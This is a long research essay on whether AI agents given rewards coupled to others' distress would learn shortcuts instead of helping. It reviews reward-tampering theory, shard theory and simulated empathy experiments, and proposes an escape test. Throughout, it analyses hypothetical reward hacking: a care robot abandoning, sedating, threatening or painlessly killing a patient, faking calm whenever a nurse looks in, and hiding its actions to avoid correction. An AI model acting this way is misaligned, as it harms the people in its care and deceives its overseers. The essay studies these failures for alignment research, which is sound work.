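A shortcut is behaviour that earns a reward without producing the result the reward was meant to bring about. An observer's reward may be relief from her own distress or the sight of a calmer face, while the intended result is that the sufferer fares better. So changing how someone feels is a shortcut only when it replaces something the person needs more, or takes away something they would not have given up for that change.

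Morphine for a broken leg relieves only the pain, but it isn't a shortcut if someone also sets the bone. The patient is better off without the pain, and most patients would ask for the drug. Numbing a footballer's injured ankle so that he can finish the match may be a shortcut, because the pain was keeping him off the ankle. The team benefits from having a player who looks fit, but playing on may worsen his injury.

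Sedation can be the best help available to a dying patient if doctors can't cure her, nothing weaker controls her breathlessness, and she asks to sleep through her last days. It can still look like silencing, since she stops moaning and her family no longer has to hear it. Sedation would be a shortcut if she was restless because of a full bladder, which a nurse could have emptied, and her relatives asked for a higher dose because they found her restlessness hard to watch. It would also be a shortcut if she had wanted to stay awake, despite the pain, until her son arrived.

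Whether a comforting lie takes the place of help depends largely on what the person could have done with the truth. A man who asks whether his cancer is back, and is falsely told that it isn't, feels better but loses the chance to choose a treatment or put his affairs in order. The lie soothes him instead of helping him, even if the doctor told it out of pity. But if a woman with severe dementia asks every evening when her dead husband will be home, the truth would give her the same shock each time, and she couldn't remember it long enough to use it. She loses much less by being lied to, though a carer might do better still by asking her about him.

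The hardest case is a drug that makes the sufferer feel better. Suppose a man has been unhappy for a year, mostly because of his marriage, and has said he doesn't want medication. Every morning his sister puts a drug in his coffee that makes him content. His smiles are sincere, so she has changed how he feels as well as how he appears. If welfare depended only on how people feel, she would have helped him.

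The man wanted a better marriage, or the resolve to leave it, and the drug his sister gives him provides neither. It may even remove his reason to try, since he knew something was wrong because he was unhappy. It also overrides a decision he had already made. So the drug is a shortcut, even though his sister may love him and gain nothing from it except seeing him smile. Her compassion is aimed at his mood, and she has to keep the drug secret because she knows he would refuse it.

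## Whether an AI rewarded through others' distress would learn the same shortcuts

An AI whose reward depends on other people's distress might take the same kind of shortcut as the sister who drugs her brother's coffee. Steven Byrnes raised this worry in an online exchange with Marc Carauleanu about a talk on self-other overlap. Byrnes thought an AI that suffers when it sees people suffer and enjoys seeing them happy might make people happier, but he found three other outcomes equally plausible. The AI might painlessly kill everyone. It might learn to direct its attention so that human suffering no longer triggered its distress. Or it might empathize with very happy imaginary friends or cartoon characters, find this far more satisfying than dealing with people, and painlessly get rid of people so that it could concentrate on these characters.

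Carauleanu agreed that the talk had simplified matters. He said that an AI that tries to preserve itself, and represents others as it represents itself, also has a reason to preserve them and to build the same overlap between self and other into any successor. He added that this works only if these incentives outweigh competing ones, and he considers that problem solvable.

Byrnes answered that his three endings needed no competing incentive. He described a water company that gives customers a gift card whenever they use less water than the month before. Some customers will save water, but others will leave the taps running every other month so that their use falls the next month. In his view, a reward based on others' suffering could likewise produce both help and mass killing.

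They disagreed partly about wording, since Carauleanu also used "competing" for harmful incentives that arise from the overlap itself. But the wording affects where a designer looks for the fault. An engineer who believes that something else is tempting customers to waste water will try to find and remove it, when she should change the terms of the gift card.

### From a person's welfare to an agent's reward

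Suppose a care robot looks after an old man with a broken hip, and its designers have given it a coupled reward. His welfare affects that reward only through a chain of causes:

welfare → felt state → signal → observation → internal representation → reward

The broken hip causes him pain, and the pain makes him groan. The robot's microphone records the groan, its network turns the recording into something like "he is in pain", and a rule turns that into a number. Getting the hip treated changes everything in the chain. The robot can also step in further along:

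| Link it changes | Shortcut | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Felt state | Sedating him | The broken hip |
| Signal | Threatening him until he stops groaning | The hip and the pain |
| Observation | Leaving the room | The hip, the pain and the groans |
| Internal representation | Learning to ignore groans, or to treat them as noise | All of these, and the recording |
| Reward | Overwriting the number | Everything, including its belief that he is in pain |

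The painless killing in Byrnes's example ends the felt state along with the person. Inventing imaginary friends changes the internal representation, as do most of the ways he thinks people stop sympathizing. He also gives human examples of changing someone's felt state against their wishes. *Social drives 1* argues that sympathy gives people some motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink, and that in the past it gave them some motive for lobotomies.

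Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a formal way to find such openings, using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if that thing lies on a path from the agent's actions to its reward. Every link in the old man's chain lies on such a path. But they stress that the diagram can only rule out such a reason, so the chain shows where the robot could take a shortcut but not whether it would.

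Expressing distress also gives the sufferer some power over the helper. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.8, a language model made by Anthropic, received a message from another AI agent working on a mathematical proof. Claude could reply or carry on with its own, separate work. The experimenters varied the distress expressed in the message across five levels and recorded 150 decisions at each. Claude almost never replied when the message expressed moderate frustration or less, and almost always replied when the other agent said it was stuck, frustrated or demoralized.

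That may be sensible, because an agent that says it is stuck probably needs help more. But an agent in equal trouble that complained less might get no reply. Byrnes points out that people can exploit anyone who cares about them by displaying the right emotions, as Mandeville's beggar did by showing his sores.

### The five premises

Five things have to be true for a coupled reward to teach an agent shortcuts:

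1. The reward depends on how the agent represents the other's state.
2. Things other than help can change that representation.
3. Some of them cost the agent less than helping.
4. Training finds them.
5. Nothing else penalizes them enough to make helping the better option.

If all five hold, training will strengthen a shortcut at the expense of helping. A serious objection exists to each.

### Whether the agent would keep reacting to others' distress

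The first premise may fail because self-other overlap wears off. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (Millidge, 2023) explains how overlap could make a selfish learner care about others by accident. A brain can't try out every situation, so it learns to predict how rewarding a new situation will be from its resemblance to earlier ones. Storing separate ideas of being hurt for oneself and for everybody else would be wasteful. A brain that uses the same idea for both will represent "I am hurt" and "she is hurt" in similar ways, and may predict something bad for itself in both cases. In Millidge's account, empathy begins as this error, and evolution then builds on it or, for instance towards rivals, suppresses it.

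Byrnes objects that learning corrects errors. In the exchange with Carauleanu, he imagined someone who likes cookies. She expects a value of 10 when she is about to eat one and, because of the overlap, a value of 2 when Joe is. Her own cookie brings her a reward of 10, but Joe's brings her nothing. Each time Joe eats one, the learning rule compares the 2 she expected with the 0 she received and lowers the estimate. If each correction halves the error, the estimate falls from 2 to 1, then to 0.5 and 0.25, and before long she doesn't care whether Joe gets a cookie.

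In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes makes the same argument about food. A child who loves tofu may like feta on first seeing it, because the two look alike. After one bite, the child's opinion of feta no longer depends on tofu.

Carauleanu suggested that the error might survive when little is at stake. Monkeys take risks for small amounts of juice, and a person might similarly go on acting as if Joe's cookie could please her, because she loses little by being wrong. Byrnes found this unrealistic, because someone who is indifferent to peanut butter cookies won't take one from a plate labelled "peanut butter" in case the label is wrong, and she can be even surer that a cookie in Joe's mouth is not in her own. Both men suspect that human brains have a special mechanism that keeps empathy from wearing off, and a machine would have such a mechanism only if somebody built it.

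This is a good reason to doubt that overlap alone would last. It doesn't apply when the reward itself depends on how others are doing, because the agent then does lose reward when someone suffers and has no error to correct. Such rewards are possible. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) built simulated agents whose own condition worsens with a partner's distress. David Silver, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, suggests something related for future AI in an interview that Byrnes quotes in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Silver describes a system that supports human well-being, understands people's "distress signals" and "happiness signals", and would change its goal if it began to cause distress.

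An agent that has unlearned its distress at others' suffering can look much like one that has learned to avoid triggering it. Byrnes told Millidge that he still cringes when he sees someone punched in the stomach, but might stop if he saw it every day. His brain might have corrected its prediction, but he thought it more likely that he would have learned to direct his attention so that the cringe never started. Millidge favoured a general loss of sensitivity, because people also grow used to others' intense pleasure. If they were steering their attention towards whatever felt best, they should seek that pleasure out.

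Another commenter on Millidge's essay gave a clear example of avoidance. He likes hamburgers and expects that watching how the meat is produced would put him off them, so he doesn't think about it. He can still feel disgust, but he rarely does anything that would trigger it.

One could test whether a robot has unlearned its reaction to others' distress or learned to avoid them by giving it a longer route around a man groaning in a corridor. A robot that has unlearned the reaction would drive straight past him because his groans no longer affect it, while one that has learned avoidance would take the detour. The distinction matters for repairs, since a mechanism that preserved the reaction would prevent the first robot's indifference but would also preserve the second robot's reason to take the detour.

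### Why closing one's eyes doesn't get rid of a spider

The second premise is weaker if the reward depends on what the agent believes. The robot can avoid its loss by leaving the room only if the loss depends on seeing or hearing the old man. Byrnes uses his spider example to explain what a brain would learn if its rewards depended on sight alone.

A brain can inherit a circuit that reacts to the sight of a large spider, but not one that directly detects a spider behind the sofa, because nothing in view shows that it is there. Suppose that only the sight of a spider brings a negative reward. A woman may at first also fear the hidden spider, because the thought of it resembles the sight of one. But she gets no negative reward while the spider is out of sight, so learning corrects this fear, just as it corrected the pleasure in Joe's cookie.

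To prevent this, the resemblance between seeing a spider and believing one is near has to affect the reward itself. Byrnes proposes that part of the brain learns to predict the innate reaction and feeds its prediction into the circuit that produces reward. That belief then brings a real negative reward, so the fear persists.

Few artificial agents work like this. In *Reward function design* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward rule "behaviorist" if it doesn't depend on the agent's thoughts, and says almost every rule in the technical literature is behaviorist.

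Everitt and colleagues analyse a similar shortcut in machines. In their example, an agent moves around a grid and earns reward for the diamonds it can see in a goal area. It can also stick pictures of diamonds onto its camera lens. If the reward depends on the camera image, the agent earns the most by covering its view with these pictures and going to the goal area. If the reward depends on the agent's belief about where the diamonds are, the pictures need not earn it anything, because it can remember putting them there.

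They say this solution works only if observations sometimes reveal the truth, the reward rule interprets the agent's beliefs correctly, and the agent has no reason to change how it forms beliefs. Everitt and colleagues describe a planning agent that meets the last condition because it judges its future plans by its present way of forming beliefs. An agent that learns from the beliefs it ends up with lacks this protection. If watching television raises the robot's reward by weakening its belief that the old man is in pain, training will reinforce watching television, as in Byrnes's second ending.

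Tying the reward to the robot's belief about the old man's pain also doesn't rule out sedation, because a robot that sedates him correctly believes that he is no longer in pain.

### What each response costs

In some cases a shortcut loses the robot fewer points than helping, and a small calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose the old man's distress is 10 and will last five steps if the robot doesn't intervene. The reward gives his distress a weight of 0.5, so the robot loses 5 points a step. It acts after the first step and loses more points for the time and energy its action takes. If it helps, it loses another 12, for a total loss of 5 + 12 = 17. If it leaves, it loses another 1, for a total of 6.

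| Response | Cost of acting | Total if reward follows sight | Total if reward follows belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −25 | −25 |
| Help | 12 | −17 | −17 |
| Leave | 1 | −6 | −22 |
| Fake calm | 4 | −9 | −25 |
| Train attention away | 6 | −11 | −11 |
| Sedate him | 5 | −10 | −10 |

In the last column, suffering that the robot believes in but can't observe counts 80% as much as suffering it observes, or 4 points a step. A robot that leaves loses 5 points for the first step, 1 for leaving and 16 for the remaining four steps, a total of 22. A robot that knows it has faked the old man's calm loses 25, the same as for doing nothing.

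If the reward depends on the distress the robot sees, leaving is the best response, even if the robot is made more sensitive to distress. Doubling the weight on distress to 1 raises the total loss to 22 for helping and 11 for leaving. The gap remains 11 points because both responses end the loss from distress after the first step and differ only in the penalty for the action itself. The higher weight would make doing nothing less attractive compared with either response.

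If the reward depends on what the robot believes about others' suffering, helping scores better than leaving or faking, but only if unseen suffering counts for more than 55% as much as seen suffering. Below that level, the robot again loses fewer than 17 points in total by leaving, so leaving beats helping. If the robot can give up 6 points to train itself not to attend to the suffering, its belief fades and it loses only 11. It loses even fewer points through sedation in this example, though the 5 points assigned to sedation are arbitrary, and a robot without access to drugs would lose far more.

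Helping can become the better choice when the pain recurs. If the old man's pain returns every day until someone treats his hip, leaving reduces the robot's reward by 6 each day, or 18 over three days, while helping reduces it by 17 once. A robot that takes account of the whole week should therefore help, provided it doesn't discount the later days too heavily. But permanently training its attention away from his pain would also reduce its reward only once, and by less than helping would.

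The shortcuts may also have drawbacks that the table leaves out. A robot would be unwise to disable its camera to avoid seeing the old man, because it needs the camera to avoid falling down the stairs. Everitt and colleagues describe this deterrent and add that it disappears when the reward relies on a separate sensor. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that earns reward for a user's daily steps and attaches her step tracker to a paint shaker, which it can do without losing anything it needs.

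A coupled reward also rises when the other person is well, which gives the robot a reason to stay. Suppose the old man would enjoy 20 good steps after treatment, each worth 1 point to the robot. Helping him would then total 3, while leaving for good would still total −6 and killing him painlessly would total −5 at best. So Byrnes's first ending follows most easily if the reward registers only distress, or if the agent expects people's lives to contain more bad than good. His third ending avoids this difficulty because imaginary friends can supply the happiness the agent loses by abandoning real people.

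The third premise therefore holds only in some situations. Shortcuts have the greatest advantage when helping takes a lot of effort or time, or may not work, as is the case for many of the people who most need help.

### Rewarding an agent for relieving distress it caused

A designer might prefer to reward relief instead of penalizing distress. But if she gives the robot half a point for every point by which the old man's distress falls, and no penalty when it rises, she rewards it for hurting him first. The robot can frighten him, which raises his distress from 0 to 10, then comfort him until it returns to 0 and collect 5 points. It can repeat this indefinitely.

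Agents have found such cycles in practice. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes an earlier bicycle-riding agent that was meant to reach a goal and was rewarded for moving towards it. The agent learned to ride in small circles, collecting the reward repeatedly without reaching the goal.

Rewarding the signed change removes the profit. The robot now loses 5 points when the old man's distress rises by 10 and regains 5 when it falls, so frightening and comforting him brings nothing and wastes effort. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some well-known failures of this kind to rewards that lack the following form:

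F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is a score for each situation, called its potential, *s* is the situation before a step, *s′* is the one after it, and γ is the discount for later rewards. For the old man, the potential could be −0.5 times his distress. Wiewiora (2003) explains that with such a reward, a cycle that returns to its starting point brings no net benefit. Ng and colleagues also prove that adding F to any existing reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, and that without further assumptions, adding a reward of another form can.

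This result means that if the existing reward makes it best to ignore the old man, adding the signed change, F, leaves it best to ignore him, although it may alter what the agent learns along the way. The signed change also rewards escape as much as help. If the robot leaves the room and the distress it registers falls from 10 to 0, it gets the same 5 points as it would for relieving his pain.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) shows that even the exact formula can give an agent a small bonus for standing still. This happens when the potential is negative and later rewards count for less, and the bonus grows with the agent's distance from its goal. With a γ of 0.99 and the old man's distress at 10, the robot would gain 0.05 points for every step in which his distress stayed the same. The bonus doesn't change the best long-run behaviour, but it could mislead an agent that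 is still learning.

Copying human feelings wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem. Byrnes notes that people often feel better after relieving someone's suffering than they did before the suffering began, which he attributes to the pleasure of approval. A machine that was rewarded more for relieving distress than it was penalized for the distress itself could increase its total reward by causing distress and then relieving it.

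### Whether training would find the shortcuts

The fourth premise assumes that training leads an agent to whatever earns the most reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputes a common version of this idea. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* quotes and endorses his claim that reward "is not the trained agent's optimization target". Reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that came before it. An agent rewarded for putting away rubbish will mostly have been attending to rubbish, so it may come to care about rubbish rather than reward. Shard theory, the broader view behind this argument, holds that training builds up many such values, each active in particular situations.

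This suggests a way to teach real helping. Suppose the designers first train the care robot in a room with no door and no drugs, where it can't disable its sensors or silence anyone. Doing nothing brings a reward of −25 and helping brings −17, so training reinforces going to the old man, finding out what is wrong and fetching what he needs. When the designers later add a door, the robot may not try it. If it can think ahead, it may even avoid the door because the man would get no help if it left.

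People resist rewards in this way. Byrnes gives the example of someone who refuses an addictive drug because she doesn't want to become an addict. The drug would bring her a large reward, but her learned values count against taking it, and she acts on those values. Turner advises keeping an agent's reward button out of its reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do.

The plan has two weaknesses. Agents usually do some random exploration during training, and a robot that happens to go through the door will lose 6 points instead of 17. If training continues, that smaller loss will make the robot more likely to leave next time. The designers could end training before they add the door, but then the robot couldn't learn anything new about its patients.

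The second weakness is that the designers could not tell what the robot had learned in the closed room. Treating the man's hip, ending his pain and stopping his groans always happened together there, so training strengthened all three equally. A robot that had come to value quiet would behave like one that had come to value his recovery. The onlooker who saw a woman call an ambulance for the fallen cyclist could not tell her motive either, because she had no corner to turn to escape the sight of him. To find out which the robot valued, the designers would have to give it an easier way to get quiet than treating the man.

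Turner's argument also applies more to overwriting the reward number than to silencing the person in distress. Turner distinguishes an agent that pursues the number for its own sake from one that finds an unintended way of earning it, and agrees that language models often do the latter. It is hard to explain why an agent would overwrite the number unless it was interested in the number, but it could learn to silence someone without that interest. The adults who shook babies because it stopped the crying didn't need a theory of reward, and a robot could learn to threaten its patient in the same way.

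Turner's claim was about agents that learn habits from past rewards without planning ahead. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern replied that many kinds of reinforcement learning do make reward the agent's target. An agent that plans by predicting the reward of each action could compare −17 with −6 and leave, even if it had never gone through the door before. Early training in a closed room protects such an agent only if it plans by its learned values rather than by predicted reward.

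The people who build AI may pursue reward even if their agents don't. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of the robot and keeps the one with the highest score. If one version happens to have learned to leave, the company will keep that one unless someone watches what it does.

An agent would probably learn some shortcuts in training and miss others. Leaving takes only a few movements that a robot makes anyway, so random exploration should find it quickly. Sedation requires drugs, a dose and some knowledge of what the drugs do, so an agent would have to plan it or be very lucky.

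### Penalties for leaving, faking and drugging

Designers can try to make the fifth premise false by penalizing the shortcuts they know about. Byrnes says the usual practice is to train the agent, see what it does, and if it does something unwanted, change the reward or the surroundings and train it again. He expects this to work well for a while. If the designers subtract 22 points when the care robot abandons a patient, leaving scores −28 instead of −6, which is worse than helping. But faking calm, sedating the patient and training its attention away would still score higher than helping, so the designers would have to penalize those too.

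The penalty for leaving also applies only when someone notices. If the robot is caught less than half the time, its average loss from leaving stays below 17, and leaving is still better than helping. In *Reward function design*, Byrnes argues more generally that a penalty for lying or stealing also penalises getting caught, and he expects training to teach an AI to avoid getting caught. Penalties for obvious shortcuts could therefore favour subtle ones. A robot that can't leave might stay by the bed and make the old man look comfortable whenever a nurse comes in.

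Silver's proposal offers another safeguard, since people could give the system feedback as it learned. A relative who noticed that the old man had gone oddly quiet could complain, and the reward would change. Byrnes replies that an AI could also earn a better score by forcing people to give good feedback, or by modifying them so that they show more happiness. Feedback still makes cheating harder, because the robot would have to deceive the relative as well as silence the old man, and today's designers can correct many failures this way. Byrnes worries more about a future AI that plans well enough to expect correction and hides what it is doing.

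Other rewards might also discourage escape. People who would like to look away often stay because they love the sufferer or want others' approval, and a care robot might enter the old man's room because it is rewarded for delivering his medicines. But that reward only brings the robot to his bedside. It could still put down the tablets without registering his groans and go on to the next room, and its records would show an on-time visit.

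## Experiments with artificial agents that share another's state

Researchers have built simple agents with coupled rewards, and these agents do help. In the most direct test, Yoshida and Man gave an agent food that it could eat or pass to a partner that had none.

Each agent has an energy level and a set point, which is the level it should stay near. Its drive, D, measures how far its energy is from the set point, and its reward at each step is the fall in that drive:

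reward = β(D before the step − D after it)

Here β is a constant that sets the size of the reward. An agent gains reward as it approaches its set point and loses reward as it drifts away. As with the care robot rewarded for the signed change in distress, causing hunger and then relieving it yields no net reward.

To couple the agents, Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to the agent's own:

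D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner)

### Four kinds of agent in three worlds

The simplest world is modelled on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. Two agents each have high or low energy. At every step, an agent with high energy has a one-in-ten chance of dropping to low, and it stays there until it eats. Only one agent, the possessor, can act, and it can only eat or pass food. A run lasts up to 2,000 steps but ends early if either agent spends ten steps in a row at low energy.

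Yoshida and Man compared four conditions, with 20 training runs of each:

| Condition | Possessor observes the partner's energy | Partner's drive counts | What the possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Passed food mainly when the partner needed it |

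Agents shared food when they were coupled to their partner, losing points when it was hungry, but not when they could only observe its need. The cognitive agent, which observes without coupling, resembles a swindler who reads people well without caring about them. The affective agent is coupled but can't detect when its partner is hungry, so it feeds the partner too often. Helping well required both coupling and information about the partner's need.

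The uncoupled agents' failure is unsurprising, since Yoshida and Man show that if only its own energy counts, the agent with the food always does best by eating it, even though its partner's collapse ends the run for both. The more informative result is that a weight of one half was enough for the agents to learn to share.

Agents with coupling also learned to share when helping took many steps. In the second world, a row of five squares, the partner is confined to the left end and the food is at the right end. The possessor has to walk to the food, pick it up, carry it back and pass it to the partner. In the third world, both agents roam a two-dimensional field. An agent whose energy falls too low can't move, and rare accidents can immobilize a healthy one, so either may need the other to bring food. In one sequence, a red agent fetched food for a stranded blue agent, which could then move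 again. Agents without coupling did not learn to help in either world.

The two agents in the field ran the same network and learned from pooled experience, so even without coupling each had a possible reason to help, which was to keep a future helper alive. That reason wasn't enough to make the uncoupled agents help. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) had already reported these three worlds. The 2025 paper adds a version in which the possessor has to infer how hungry its partner is.

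### Reading hunger from a display

In the first version, the possessor's reward rule uses the partner's exact energy level. Real helpers have only signals of another's state, so Yoshida and Man gave each agent a display, a set of five numbers that changes with its energy, much as a face changes with hunger. Both agents produce their displays in the same way.

The possessor has access to both its own energy level and its own display, so it can train a small network, the reader, to estimate energy from a display. It then applies the reader to the partner's display, and its drive includes the resulting estimate of the partner's hunger instead of the true value.

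These are the average numbers of steps for which both agents survived in the row of squares:

| Condition | Trained reader | Untrained reader |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 342 to 356 | 295 to 368 |
| Affective | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Full | 2,625 to 2,812 | 1,125 to 1,182 |

The ranges cover two variants, in which the possessor observed either the raw display or the reader's estimate. The cognitive figures are close to those expected if nobody fed the partner. Energy falls by 0.003 a step and a run ends when it reaches −1, so a partner that starts at its set point of 0 and never eats lasts 333 steps.

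Training the reader clearly helped in the full condition. In the affective condition, the results varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance.

Yoshida and Man did not expect an untrained reader to help. One possible reason it did is that even a random network's output changes with the partner's energy, and feeding the partner sometimes moves that output in the right direction. If so, the possessor was improving a number that had little to do with hunger, and the partner benefited by luck.

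### Why these agents had no way to escape

The possessor has no action that lets it escape the partner's hunger. In the row of squares, it can move left or right, pick up food, eat it or pass it. It can't block its view of the partner's display, and it can change that display only by changing the partner's energy. Agents in the open field can walk away from each other, but this brings no relief, because the partner's true energy counts at any distance.

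The possessor also can't gain by misreading the display. The reader learns only to match the possessor's own energy, without using the reward, so its training doesn't favour estimates that make the partner look well fed. The partner's death doesn't bring relief either, because the run ends there and the possessor never recovers the points it lost while the partner starved.

The possessor is therefore in the same position as Batson's participants who had to keep watching Elaine. The experiments show that coupling can produce help when nothing else would lower the agent's distress. As with the care robot trained in a closed room, they can't show whether the agent values the partner's energy or only a low distress reading.

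### Earlier agents and their exits

Most earlier agents of this kind also had no useful way to escape the state they shared. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) trained a robot to estimate how good its own position would be if it swapped places with another agent, and to give that estimate some weight in its choices. In one world, the robot shared a room with a cat, and either could harm the other in a collision. In another, it could leave batteries for a person who would get more use out of them. Robots that gave the other agent more weight harmed fewer cats and took fewer batteries. The robot gained nothing by looking away from the cat, because the program made this estimate even when the cat was out of the robot's view.

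However, a harmed cat left the room, so the robot could get rid of it. Removing the cat also made the room safer for the robot, and the more selfish robots did this more often. This is some evidence that taking another's position into account can discourage an agent from removing the other. But the robot earned a point for every step it survived, so by its own standards the cat's life was worth continuing. If the reward had been based only on distress, taking the cat's position into account might have encouraged the robot to remove it.

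Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022), in *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, came closer to building empathic distress. Their agent first bumps into a dangerous object, which damages its steering, puts it in a "pain" state and turns it red. It learns to associate red with that state. Later, from behind a wall, it sees a companion turn red and enters a similar state itself. When it happens to touch a switch that frees the companion, the companion turns green, the agent's own "pain" ends, and that relief is its reward. After more practice it goes straight to the switch. The reward depends entirely on the companion's colour, so turning the companion green without freeing it would presumably have earned the same reward, but the agent had no way to do that.

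Some of the same researchers later built a more elaborate model, described in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024). They report that more empathic agents were more willing to interrupt their own tasks to relieve another's distress. They also tested agents that could observe only part of their surroundings, and it would be worth looking for avoidance in that setting.

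In *EMOTE* (2024), Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues dropped the assumption that the other agent wants what the learner wants. Their learner infers the other agent's reward from its behaviour and can add that reward to its own, for instance when the other agent is locked behind a door the learner could open. The learner receives a record of what the other agent sees and does, so it wouldn't lose that information by turning away.

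### Recent experiments without an escape test

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether an agent whose reward is coupled to another's still helps when it can easily avoid or alter the other's signal. The published tests of self-other overlap training measure deception, not avoidance. But several recent studies come close enough to suggest how such a test should work.

*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) rebuilt Yoshida and Man's comparison with a small hand-designed agent that plans ahead but doesn't learn. The agent chooses the actions it predicts will leave its own internal state in the best condition. In a one-step version, it starts with an energy of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. It eats the food if the weight on its partner's distress is below about 0.91 and passes it to the partner if the weight is higher. Passing the food leaves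 the agent with an energy of 0.54 instead of 0.79, and the partner with 0.44 instead of 0.19.

In a longer task, the agent had to carry food along a corridor. It stopped helping when Sanyal either cut the coupling or fed it a false reading of the partner's energy. The partner was as hungry as before when the reading was false, so the helping depended on the signal. But Sanyal altered the reading from outside, and the agent had no action that could alter it.

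Stronger coupling didn't always produce more help. When the corridor agents used little energy, a coupling weight of 0.25 was enough to make them help. When they used more, they didn't help even at a weight of 1, the highest Sanyal tried. These agents had no exit, so they bore the coupled distress. An exit that took little energy might have been most useful to them in those conditions, since helping took too much.

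Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, found the same difference between predicting a partner's behavior and valuing its outcomes in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Agents that predicted their partner's moves but gave its points no weight hardly ever cooperated with each other. When both agents weighted the other's points equally with their own, both cooperated in about 83% of rounds.

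An agent with a weight of 0.6 also kept cooperating with a partner that always defected. It predicted the defections almost perfectly, yet earned nothing while the partner collected 5 points a round. A person would probably stop playing or stop caring. This agent could do neither, so its cooperation is little evidence of how it would behave if it could. It also had no signal to mask, because the partner's points counted directly.

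In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), an "empathy incentive" led an agent to smash vats with people trapped inside, while a penalty for side effects stopped it from smashing empty ones. In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) looked for shared representations of self and other in small networks that played a cooperative game. These networks learned from examples, not from a coupled reward that they could have earned by a shortcut.

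In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed conversations in which one AI agent was abusive to another, and could either intervene or carry on reviewing other conversations. In three of the six abusive conversations, its choice depended on how many others would go unreviewed if it intervened. It always intervened when that number was below three, and did so less often as the number rose towards 200. The study also measured comfort separately from practical help. Claude was relatively generous with comfort, and GPT-5.5 with practical help. This distinction would be useful in an escape test, because a kind message may change what a struggling agent writes without solving its problem.

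The researchers did not give these models a coupled reward, and they do not settle what motivated the models. The models may have considered the other agent's welfare, or they may have had a general aversion to text that expresses distress. Giving a model a way to mute the other agent could help distinguish these explanations.

### An escape test for machines

Only a few changes would turn Yoshida and Man's row of squares into an escape test. The version with displays is the right one to start with, because its reward depends on a signal that the agent could avoid or fake.

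The experimenters would add a door to a side room with its own food, where the possessor can't perceive the partner's display, and a screen that hides the partner's display and shows that of a well-fed agent instead. Neither changes the partner's energy, which the experimenters would record separately. They would then vary the penalty for using each, from zero to more than the possessor could gain by feeding the partner.

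The original settings suggest what penalties to try. The drive is the square of the energy level and β is 100, so a partner with an energy of −0.5 accounts for 100 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5 lost points. One meal raises the partner's energy to −0.4 and recovers 4.5 of those points, while the screen recovers all 12.5 at once.

Feeding can also recover nearly all the points, but slowly. A round trip takes ten steps, during which the partner uses up part of the next meal, so feeding takes about seven trips. Rewards count for 1% less with each step of delay, so the points recovered by feeding are worth only about 9 at the start. A possessor that maximized its reward should therefore prefer a lasting screen if the penalty for using it were less than about 3 points. A screen that soon fell down would be worth less, since the possessor would lose the points again when the real display reappeared.

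Several details could spoil the test. If the partner's collapse still ended the run, the possessor might feed the partner just to keep playing, so the run should continue after a collapse, as it does in Sanyal's experiments. The dead partner's drive should then stay at its worst value, or letting the partner die would give the possessor another way to escape its hunger. The experimenters also have to decide how much of the partner's hunger the possessor registers from the side room. It could register none, so that its reward depends on what it sees, or keep its last estimate, which is closer to a reward that depends on what it believes.

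The possessor must also have tried the door and the screen often enough to learn what they do, just as Batson's participants had to believe that they could leave. Otherwise it might keep feeding only because it never discovered the alternative. Uncoupled agents should face the same choices, to test whether the door is useful for some other reason. A dummy screen that takes the same effort to use but hides nothing would show whether the agent uses the real one for its effect on the display.

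The calculation shows which behavior would maximize the reward, but a trained agent may do something else. By Turner's argument, an agent that first learned to feed its partner might keep doing so after an easier option became available. The experimenters should therefore give some agents the door and screen from the start, and others only after they have learned to feed. Once the second group has the door and screen, the experimenters should observe those agents with learning turned off, then resume training.

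| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Agents that always had a cheap door or screen use it and let the partner starve | Coupling produces help only when training finds nothing cheaper |
| Agents refuse the door but use the screen | The reward discourages leaving but not faking |
| Agents that first learned to feed switch only when training resumes | Early training created a habit that further learning removes |
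| Agents that first learned to feed keep doing so after much more training, although they have tried the cheap screen | They have come to value something other than a low reading |

The last result would be the most encouraging, but the agent might value the act of passing food rather than the partner's energy. Adding a machine that feeds the partner automatically would test this, because an agent that valued passing food would keep bringing meals the partner no longer needed, while one that valued the partner's energy could stop.

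## Language models trained on people's reactions

Nobody seems to have given an agent with a coupled reward an easy escape, but companies already train chatbots on how people react to them. These chatbots provide the closest large-scale evidence on whether such training teaches a system to help people or to take shortcuts. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in the spring of 2025.

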